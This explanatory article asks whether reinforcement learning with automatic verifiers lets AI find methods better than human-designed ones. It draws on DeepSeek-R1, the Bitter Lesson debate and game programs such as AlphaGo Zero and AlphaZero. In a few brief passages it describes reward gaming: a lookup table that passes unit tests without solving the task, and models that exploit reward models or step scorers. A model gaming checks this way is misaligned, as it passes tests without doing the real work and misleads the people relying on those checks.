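# Whether learned reasoning can exceed human-designed methods when success can be checked automatically

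## Verifiable rewards, learned reasoning and human-designed methods

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program makes an attempt, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely next time. Researchers have applied the method to games and control problems for decades. Since late 2024, AI companies have also used it on a large scale to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to solve mathematics and programming problems. In much of this work, software computes the reward by checking whether the attempt succeeded, without anyone judging how the model reached its answer.

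People have spent centuries developing methods for playing Go, factoring numbers and proving theorems, and they have written many of those methods into software. A program that is rewarded only for succeeding gets no extra reward for using them. Some researchers therefore expect this kind of training to produce better methods than people can design. Others think it mostly refines and recombines what people have already supplied.

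### Verifiers and verifiable rewards

A verifier is a procedure that automatically decides whether an attempt succeeded. In Go, for example, a program applies the rules at the end of a game to count each side's points and determines the winner. The count doesn't depend on whether a Go teacher would have approved of the moves.

Unit tests are another automatic check. They run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with known answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, gives the example of a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number. The tests require 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. A function that calls itself, a loop and a closed formula would all pass, but so would a table holding only those three answers.

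In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. The user writes the theorem's claim in that language (the formal statement) and then supplies a proof. The software rejects the proof if any step does not follow and otherwise accepts it, however long or ugly the argument is.

A verifiable reward is a training signal from a verifier, a program that checks answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these signals to train language models. Lambert and colleagues, who coined the name, first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. But many tasks have no single true answer to compare against, only a function that checks whether an answer is correct. This matters for novelty because such a function gives the same reward to a correct solution that nobody has written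 down before as it does to a known one.

In the older way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward. Developers have little choice but to use this method when a task has no answer key. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost, where clarity and helpfulness count. But a reward model only approximates human preferences, and long training tends to produce answers that it overrates. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it avoided reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason. For general tasks, it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

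Ratings also bring human taste into the reward. A rater who cannot follow an unfamiliar derivation may well mark it down, while a proof assistant accepts it if it is valid. A verifier can still accept an incorrect attempt, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the method's only failure mode.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799. He thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. MathWorld's *Jevons' Number* gives the answer as 89,681 × 96,079. A reader with a pencil can confirm this in a minute by adding 89,681 × 96,000 = 8,609,376,000 and 89,681 × 79 = 7,084,799. Finding the factors takes longer. Someone who tries each prime in turn will do more than eight thousand divisions before reaching 89,681.

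A better method greatly shortens the search. Pierre de Fermat's seventeenth-century method looks for a square that exceeds the target by another square, because a² − b² equals (a − b)(a + b). The first whole number whose square is larger than Jevons's number is 92,825. Counting up from there, the 56th candidate, 92,880, works because its square exceeds the target by 10,233,601, which is 3,199². The factors are therefore 92,880 − 3,199 and 92,880 + 3,199. According to *Decimal expansion of Jevon's number*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), the computer scientist Donald Knuth remarked that Fermat could have done this in under ten minutes on the back of an envelope.

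Jevons badly overrated the difficulty of his own puzzle, but he was right that an operation can be easy and its inverse hard. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, whichever method produced them. Whoever builds the verifier has to know how to multiply, but does not have to know Fermat's method or any other method of factoring.

Many tasks lack this property. Jason Wei (2025) points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that a claim about a healthy diet can take years to test even though it takes seconds to state. People can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance. DeepSeek did this with exam and contest problems whose answers are numbers or expressions. It left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because their correctness was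 too hard to determine. A proof assistant can check a proof automatically once the statement and the proof are written in a formal language.

Wei then proposes a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have set it. But Wei also notes that a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular. The record therefore contains few of the hard-to-verify tasks needed to test the proportionality, so the law is better read as a forecast.

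### Base models and reasoning traces

RLVR starts from a base model, a language model that developers have trained to predict text but have not yet put through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and so a great deal of written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers that OpenAI's models had generated.

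A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. In one of Lambert's examples, a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It lists the eight primes, adds them one at a time, and puts the answer, 77, in a box. The verifier extracts the 77 and compares it with the answer key. Everything before the box is the trace, and the verifier does not score it separately. Traces can be very long on harder problems. DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens per attempt and later doubled the limit.

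In learned reasoning, a system works through problems in ways it developed during training because they earned reward. A human-designed method is a rule, heuristic or reasoning procedure that people wrote and built into a system.

### One training step

Suppose a model makes eight separate attempts at one question. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. Two attempts end in the right answer and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.

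A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, converts these rewards into weights. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, sets out, the training software subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

- The mean is 2/8 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
- Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73.
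- Each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that the tokens in correct attempts become more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. Every token in an attempt carries the same weight, so a pointless step in a correct attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem, and a sound step in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the rest. The habits that produce success separate from those that merely accompany it only over many questions. To train R1-Zero, the version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step for 10,400 steps, or more than five million attempts in total.

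R1-Zero earned reward for a correct answer and for putting its trace and answer between the required markers. It earned none for resembling human work. However, the algorithm also penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, which is initially the base model, trained on human text. In *DeepSeek-R1* this penalty was weak (a coefficient of 0.001), and the company replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

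The weights depend on how often the model already succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that if p is the share of correct attempts, a correct attempt gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Rarer successes are therefore reinforced more strongly. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets +2.65, but if six succeed, each gets only +0.58. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts includes both a success and a failure as 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is now the model's underlying chance of success on one attempt. For eight attempts, that is about 90% when p is 0.25 and about 8% when p is 0.01.

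Mroueh also works out what happens if each round of training runs to its mathematical optimum. Each attempt's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by one of two factors, one shared by all correct attempts and the other by all wrong ones. In the example above, with the drift penalty's coefficient set to 1, a single round lifts the success rate from 25% to about 77%. Each correct attempt becomes roughly three times as likely, so the odds between any two correct attempts stay the same. Under this analysis, training only redistributes probability among attempts the model could already write.

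This picture is idealised, however, because it treats each question separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so an update on one changes its behaviour on others. Researchers usually study how much this adds with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct.

### Where human design enters

"Human-designed" can refer to different parts of a system. One is the heuristics inside a solver, such as Fermat's search for squares or a chess program's table that values a rook at five pawns. To write such a heuristic, a person has to know something about how to solve the problem.

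People also design procedures for reasoning, which prescribe how to approach a problem but contain no facts about factoring or chess. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes several for language models. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps. Self-consistency samples many traces and takes the most common answer. Tree search proposes steps, evaluates partial progress and abandons weak branches.

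Even when people teach the model no method, they still choose the questions, verifier, reward formula and learning algorithm used to train it.

R1-Zero is a useful case because DeepSeek built in no heuristics for solving problems, on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit exploration. The only reasoning procedure it kept was a template that asks for reasoning first and an answer second. The set-up still took a lot of human work. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. For several thousand contest problems without public tests, the company had an earlier model write candidate tests, used correct submissions to remove the invalid ones, and kept those that exposed errors in incorrect submissions. DeepSeek's term "pure reinforcement learning" is a fair description of the training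 signal but not of the whole project, since even a model that beat every hand-written heuristic would have done so inside a set-up that people designed.

### Three senses of "exceed"

The word "exceed" can also mean several things. It may mean getting better results, such as winning more games, solving more problems or taking less time. It may mean finding methods that people had not devised. Or it may mean reaching a given level of skill without learning from records of people doing the task.

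These can easily occur separately. A modern computer can factor Jevons's number in milliseconds, a far better result than he expected of anyone, using only trial division, which schoolchildren know. A program that had never seen any human mathematics might discover Fermat's trick independently, though the trick would not be new. A language model trained on human mathematics might find a proof by a route that no mathematician had thought of, which would be new but hardly independent.

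Published claims often conflate these senses. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that training on human-written traces limits a model's performance and prevents it from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". Its main evidence is that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor. This is good evidence of better results, at least against that group of humans. It does not show that the pathways were unlike human ones, since a model can raise its score by using familiar techniques more reliably. As for independence, the paper's appendix says that exposure to written reasoning enabled the base model to produce the plausible attempts from which reinforcement learning then selects.

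## The case that learned methods surpass human ones, and the case against

DeepSeek's suspicion that human-written reasoning holds a model back has a long history in AI research. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* by Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

### The case for

Sutton argues that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that contain their designers' knowledge. In the pattern he describes, researchers build what they know into a program and are pleased when it improves. Then progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. A breakthrough finally comes from the opposite approach, when someone applies far more computation to search or learning.

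The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play also overtook methods built on human knowledge in Go. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer-vision researchers later replaced hand-designed edge detectors with neural networks.

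Sutton explains the pattern by the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make adding knowledge almost the only way to improve a program. But computing becomes much cheaper in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes. He concludes that people should build in "only the meta-methods" of discovery and leave out what they have discovered. In the factoring example, Fermat's search for squares is a discovery, while trial and error with a check at the end is a meta-method.

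The argument that learned methods surpass human ones rests on a handful of prominent cases, which mostly concern results. The statistical speech recognisers performed better, but that doesn't mean they contained a theory of speech that phoneticians had missed.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also give reasons to expect new methods. David Silver worked on game-playing programs at Google DeepMind, and the two authors think that language models lost those programs' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They argue that high-quality human data is running out and, in any case, cannot include a proof that nobody has found. A system rewarded by human raters also cannot learn a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would therefore reward measured consequences, such as exam results for a teaching assistant or tensile strength for a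 program that designs materials. A proof checker's verdict can serve the same purpose. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. An agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton want machines to do the same.

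*DeepSeek-R1* argues more specifically that human examples often leave out reflection and checking. A textbook solution usually gives the steps that worked, so a model that learns to copy such solutions gets few examples of people noticing a mistake or abandoning a bad idea.

These arguments rest on three premises:

1. The methods people have devised are a small part of the methods that would work.
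2. A reward for success does not depend on whether a person would have used the method.
3. With a sound verifier, meaning one that accepts only correct attempts, training can run for a long time without drifting away from correctness.

The conclusion is that, with enough computation, training will find better methods than people have designed.

The support for the first premise is indirect, because nobody can count the possible methods. The main evidence is that people keep replacing their own methods with better ones. The second premise is true almost by construction, apart from small additions such as DeepSeek's reward for format. The third rests on a contrast with reward models, whose mistakes can be exploited. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, describes a rule-based reward as hard to game when it measures the actual goal. *DeepSeek-R1* even forecasts that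 machines will surpass people at any task a verifier can effectively evaluate, "regardless of its complexity for humans".

However, this argument does not show that training will ever find a better method. Its premises imply only that better methods exist, that the reward would not penalize them, and that training would not go astray on the way to them. Sutton fills this gap with historical evidence that more computation did lead to better methods in chess, Go, speech and vision. Critics think language models are a different case.

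### The case against

A model cannot learn from a success it never has, and successes can easily be as rare as one in a million attempts. If a solution has twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it gets the whole solution right once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts.

The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the chance of success on each, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, set out. At one in a million, the formula gives:

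| Attempts at the problem | Chance of at least one reward |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0016% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

A set of a thousand attempts will therefore contain no successes 999 times out of 1,000. When that happens, the model learns nothing from the question. If every question had been this hard, R1-Zero's five million or so attempts, in groups of 16, would have produced about five successes. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems that most require new reasoning provide no training signal.

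Wu and colleagues note that a language model can in principle produce any finite answer, because the usual formula for choosing tokens gives every token some probability. But they argue that many correct answers are so improbable that they will never appear in a sample of practical size.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit on how much better exploration can help. They study a simplified class of models in which the learner can search for answers only by drawing samples. For each answer, they divide its probability under the best model that training could produce by its probability under the base model. The largest such ratio is the coverage coefficient. If the base model gives the only correct answer a probability of one in a million and the ideal trained model gives it one half, the ratio is 500,000.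 Unless training ties the model tightly to its starting point, any algorithm in their framework must draw at least on the order of that many samples. Good exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that the verifier has to check, but the learner must still do the computation needed to find candidates.

The next argument is that the successes come from the human text used to train the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* itself says that models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning" before any reinforcement learning, and describes the training as a way to unlock it. Wu and colleagues think it unlikely that the same training would produce advanced reasoning in GPT-2, a much weaker language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

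On this view, training mostly makes the model favour certain things it could already do. Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University call the mechanism a "rich-gets-richer" effect. Once training reinforces an attempt, the model produces it more often, so training reinforces it again. Other correct approaches can become rarer. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) adds a mathematical bound on how far one update moves the model from its current behaviour, but ten thousand small updates may still add up to a large change.

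People also supply more than text. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this objection to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, published in March 2019, the same month as Sutton's essay. He wrote that a method may reduce the need for one kind of human ingenuity while requiring ingenuity elsewhere that its admirers fail to count. TechTalks' *The real "Bitter Lesson" of artificial intelligence* (2022) gives one of his examples, the convolutional networks used for images. Their designers built in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton had also mentioned convolution, as one of the few ideas that modern vision systems keep.

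A fuller inventory would look like this:

| What people supply | Example | Whether it contains knowledge of how to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Web pages and books; AlphaProof's first 100,000 proofs | Yes, for related problems |
| Problems | Contest questions, theorem statements | Usually not, though choosing useful ones takes judgement |
| Verifier | Rules of Go, proof assistant | No |
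| Answer key | Final answers to exam questions | Someone has usually solved each problem already |
| Formal library | Definitions and theorems that a new Lean proof can cite | Yes, for earlier results |
| Network design | Convolution | Some, about the structure of the task |
| Search procedure | Number of attempts, rules for exploring a tree of moves | Usually very little |
| Partial credit | Scores for intermediate steps | Often, because someone must say what progress looks like |

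Critics conclude that training selects and recombines human material inside a human design. The inventory supports the part about design, but the items in it contain very different amounts of human knowledge. A programmer can write the rules of Go into a verifier without being able to play well. A library of proved theorems contains centuries of mathematics in machine-readable form, so a proof that cites it builds on that earlier human work.

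### Ways round the missing signal

Supporters of the first view have several replies to the arithmetic above, the simplest of which is self-play. A beginner who plays only grandmasters will lose every game and get no reward to learn from. A program that plays a copy of itself wins about half the time, whatever its level, and its opponent improves along with it. This let AlphaGo Zero start from random moves. But most problems don't come with an opponent. A hard theorem does not get easier for a weak prover, so to use self-play in mathematics, someone has to design a game that supplies problems of the right difficulty.

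A curriculum does something similar by starting with easier problems. If practice on short problems raises the model's reliability at each step of the twenty-step solution from 50% to 80%, its chance of completing all twenty steps rises from about one in a million to 0.8²⁰, or 1.15%. A group of 16 attempts then has about a 17% chance of containing a success. The model has become roughly 12,000 times more likely to solve the hard problem on each attempt, without ever having solved it in training. The main weakness of the no-signal argument is that it treats each problem in isolation.

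The example assumes that a suitable set of short problems exists and that skill at them carries over. Where that isn't so, researchers tend to intervene. Cai and colleagues first measure how many attempts a model needs for each problem, up to 256. They pick ten problems that it can solve only after many attempts and ten that are slightly too hard for it. A teacher model writes worked solutions to these twenty, following a prompt that asks for self-reflection and several approaches. The student model trains on the solutions and then returns to reinforcement learning, and the cycle runs three times. The method extends what the student models can solve within 256 attempts, but it also teaches them the habits that DeepSeek hoped would develop unaided.

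A third reply is that training can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Setlur and Kumar observe that a base model may be better at checking an answer than at producing one. It can then make an attempt, check it, revise it and check again. Longer chains of this kind are more likely to end in a correct answer, so training rewards them, and the chains grow. The base model may have all the skills needed and still have almost no chance of combining them in one long, coherent attempt. Setlur and Kumar therefore count the new combinations as discovery, though they accept that narrow training sets and short limits on length often produce only sharpening.

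Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give an exact condition for when this should work in a simplified model that already has the individual skills and must learn which to use at each step. The condition depends on the chance of final success when the model takes a given step, divided by the chance when it does not. If attempts with the step succeed 30% of the time and attempts without it 10%, the ratio is 3, and training makes the step more common. If the correct step keeps this kind of advantage throughout, the model learns the whole chain in a number of updates that grows with the square of the chain's length, whereas blind search could take exponentially long.

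The same ratio shows how training can go wrong. A weak model might set up the right equation but make so many algebra mistakes that only 5% of those attempts succeed, while guessing succeeds 10% of the time. The ratio is then one half, and training makes the correct step rarer. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a poor base model can lead training to settle on an inferior procedure even for very simple compositions. Their count of updates also leaves out failed attempts, because in their set-up the model retries each question until it succeeds. If one attempt in a million succeeds, each example in an update would take about a million attempts.

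Foster and colleagues partly avoid this problem. Under additional assumptions, a learner that explores step by step needs the base model to give a reasonable chance only to each next token, not to the whole answer. In the twenty-step example, the base model gives each correct step a chance of one half, but the whole answer a chance of one in a million.

Researchers can also change the reward. *What Broke & Why* recommends continuous rewards over all-or-nothing ones wherever possible, so that a nearly successful attempt gets a higher reward than a hopeless one. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a second model to score individual steps, but only when the verifier provides no signal, because a model trained on step scores can learn to write steps that score well while still getting the answer wrong. Partial credit from a learned scorer therefore weakens the third premise of the case for learned methods,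 that the reward and the goal are the same.

Critics can fairly say that nearly all these remedies depend on human design, but how much this matters depends on what the design contains. A person can sort numbers by size, so that a program practises factoring small ones first, without knowing Fermat's method. If the program then finds the method, the credit belongs to the training, whereas worked solutions that use the method would have shown it to the program. Sutton makes the same distinction between meta-methods and discoveries, and his recommendation still leaves people to build the meta-methods.

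Supporters of learned methods disagree about whether to start from human text. DeepSeek treats a base model, which is trained on such text, as the natural starting point. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton rejected the common view that imitating people gives a model a useful starting point for learning from experience. He has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing superintelligence through reinforcement learning, and investors valued it at $5 billion in April 2026, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). If language models fail to escape human patterns, that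 would count much more against DeepSeek's version of the argument, which relies on those models, than against Sutton's.

### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Much of the dispute is over whether training creates abilities or selects among existing ones. In a literal sense all training is selection, because the base model already gives every possible text some probability. A more useful question is how often the base model would have produced the solution. If it would have succeeded once in twenty attempts, training has made it more reliable, but if it would have needed a billion, saying it "already had" the solution is a stretch. The curriculum example also shows that a model can reach a solution by improving on other problems, with no successful attempt at this one to select. To test whether training did more than improve reliability, researchers can give the base model a very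 large number of attempts and look for problems that only the trained model solves.

The two sides also make different predictions about hand-built structure. Sutton expects it to help less as computation grows and eventually to become a handicap, while Brooks expects the need for human ingenuity to turn up somewhere else. To test this, researchers would have to remove one item of the inventory at a time, keep the computing budget the same, and measure the change in performance. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, used no human games but kept the rules and a search procedure. The items need to be considered separately because a system might need no human examples and still depend heavily on a well-chosen set of problems.

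Finally, the two sides disagree about whether the ideas that training finds are new. Test scores are little help in deciding this, so someone has to compare the methods with what people already knew. Showing that a method recombines familiar parts does not settle the question, because human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known results, and some of those proofs clearly contain new ideas. A critic who calls machine-found methods "mere recombination" needs a standard that excludes them without also excluding the best human work.

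## Strategies that game-playing programs found by self-play

Board games are the clearest test of whether training can find new methods. Experts have written down which moves they consider good, so a departure from their advice is easy to spot. Playing the game out then shows whether the departure works.

### TD-Gammon and the backgammon opening

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network to play backgammon against itself. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), he explains that the network estimates how the game will end from a given position. After the next move it makes a new estimate, and the software shifts the earlier estimate towards it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the later estimate. A setting called λ controls how far back each correction reaches. If λ is 0.7, the correction to the estimate from three moves earlier has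 a weight of 0.7³, or about 34%. The network began with random parameters, so its first games could last thousands of moves, whereas games between people usually take 50 or 60.

Tesauro first gave the network only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games against itself, it played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-made measures of important features of a position. Tesauro then added the same measures to the self-play network, and the resulting program, TD-Gammon, easily surpassed Neurogammon and every other backgammon program. In 1991 it lost to leading human players by 13 points over 51 games. A later version lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

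TD-Gammon also opened differently from the experts. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by using the 1 to put a lone checker on their 5 point. The opponent could often hit it and send it back, but if they missed, the player could quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to separate the two rearmost checkers. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which the program had played out both choices many times with different dice, and the new move came out ahead. A few top players tried it and won tournaments. Tesauro reports that by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared from tournament play.

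The analysis alone would be weak evidence, because TD-Gammon played both sides when its own choice was tested. The tournament results are more convincing, and they make this a good example of self-play finding a better method than the one experts recommended. It is weaker evidence that a program can learn without human knowledge, since TD-Gammon used the hand-made measures.

### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one. Its designers had first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games to predict expert moves, then used self-play to adjust it towards winning (Silver, 2016).

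AlphaGo's designers could estimate how likely a person was to choose any given move. According to Google, the chance for move 37 of the second game was 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway and won the game.

The 1 in 10,000 odds for move 37 are good evidence that AlphaGo was doing more than imitating people, but they don't show that a person couldn't have found the move. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. Moves this unlikely are also less rare than they sound. If 200 legal moves each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, a person will play one of them about once in 50 turns, though most will be bad moves. Move 37 was unusual because it was both unlikely and, in the view of the commentators, very good.

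### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind took the human games out. The resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, is the most informative of these experiments, because its designers also trained a network of the same design on human games for comparison. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that starts from a network with random parameters:

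1. **Search.** At each turn the program explores 1,600 lines of play. The network guides the search with a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. **Self-play.** The program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each option. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
3. **Update.** The software adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's visit counts and its estimates move closer to the actual results.
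4. **Repeat.** The improved network guides the next round of searches, which therefore produce better moves to learn from.

The update reduces (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the search's distribution over moves, and p is the network's distribution over moves.

The search can find moves to which the network initially gives a low probability. It ranks each move by its average result plus a bonus of c × P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to all moves in that position, n is the number of visits to this move and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 900. An untried move with a probability of 1% gets a bonus of 0.30, while a favourite with a probability of 50% and 600 visits gets only 0.025. An untried move starts with an average of zero,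 so the search will choose it over the favourite unless the favourite's average result is above about 0.28. If the untried move then does well, it gets more visits, and the next update to the network raises its probability.

This signal is much more informative than the single pass-or-fail reward in the language-model training described earlier. In AlphaGo Zero's self-play, one side wins every game, and the search provides a separate target for each move.

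After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. That network won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had first learned from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) says the program is strong because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The Elo ratings that Silver and colleagues published suggest this is only part of the explanation. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games.

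| Program | Started from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it still relied on human games and some hand-made inputs. Master was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and Zero was rated 327 points above Master. Removing the human material accounts for at most those 327 points, because Master and Zero also differed in other ways. For instance, Master still used fast simulated games to help evaluate positions.

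Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was weaker than the 2015 program (last row of the table). People designed the search, which added more than 2,000 points during play and supplied the training targets. They also gave the program the rules, a network suited to a grid and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing important, but no advice on which moves to play.

#### The network that learned from people

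The comparison network learned from games on KGS, an online Go server. It correctly predicted 54.3% of moves in a separate set of professional games, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after three days of self-play. Despite being worse at predicting human moves, AlphaGo Zero was beating the player built on the comparison network within its first 24 hours of training.

Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a qualitatively different strategy. However, the KGS games were between amateurs, so the experiment doesn't show how well a network would play after learning from professionals. Agreement of 49% is also high for a program that had never seen a human game. The stronger network, trained for 40 days, agreed with professionals 51.3% of the time. Self-play evidently rediscovered much of what people already knew and departed from it in places.

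AlphaGo Zero discovered on its own several joseki, the standard sequences of corner moves that Go players study. Ten hours into training, the corner sequence it played most often began with a weak move. At 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also use. It later switched to a variation that, according to Silver and colleagues, was previously unknown.

This is stronger evidence than a single surprising move, because the program had found the human sequence and played it often before switching to another. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, long chains of forced captures that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

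### AlphaZero and Stockfish

Go was a limited test of learned methods against human-designed ones because the human-designed ones were poor. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that nobody had found successful heuristics for the game. In chess, programmers had spent decades refining their heuristics, and the best programs were already far stronger than any person.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not use the symmetries of the Go board, yet it played slightly better. In chess it faced Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer-chess championship. DeepMind (2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew 839. Its score was therefore 57.5%, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. AlphaZero also won matches that began from common human openings and matches against a newer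 version of Stockfish.

Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which stops examining a line of play once it finds that the opponent has a good enough reply. It scored the positions it reached with a formula that chess programmers had written and tuned. Silver (2018) says that AlphaZero instead used a general-purpose tree search without such chess-specific refinements. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), a preprint, reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero won while examining almost 900 times fewer positions per second, which suggests that its learned evaluation of each position was much better.

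In August 2020, Stockfish's developers also adopted a learned evaluation, adding a small neural network that could score positions quickly enough for their search. At first, users could choose between the network and the old hand-written formula, according to the Stockfish blog. The team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, supplied billions of positions to train a later version of the network, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written formula in version 16.1, released in 2024.

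Stockfish's developers still kept the alpha-beta search, which uses many human-designed rules to decide which lines to focus on. When version 16 came out in 2023, Stockfish was winning the major computer tournaments, and Leela Chess Zero was the runner-up in most finals. Version 18, released in 2026, can examine more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware, and the developers say Stockfish still dominates those tournaments. They measured a further gain of up to 44 Elo points for Stockfish 19, released later that year.

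This history supports Sutton on evaluation, because a learned network made obsolete the formula that contained what programmers knew about the value of pieces and positions. The evidence on search is less clear. Sutton would expect some general form of search to survive, but not chess-specific refinements, and Stockfish has kept winning with them in the years since AlphaZero.

Stockfish also fits Brooks's argument that human ingenuity turns up elsewhere. Its developers had to find a network small enough to evaluate millions of positions per second. In version 18 they added "Threat Inputs" to the information the network receives, so people were still choosing some of its inputs. Tournament results can't show how much each part contributes, because the leading programs differ in several ways at once. Even so, the best chess program combines learned evaluation with human-designed search, and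 neither side's simplest prediction describes it well.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

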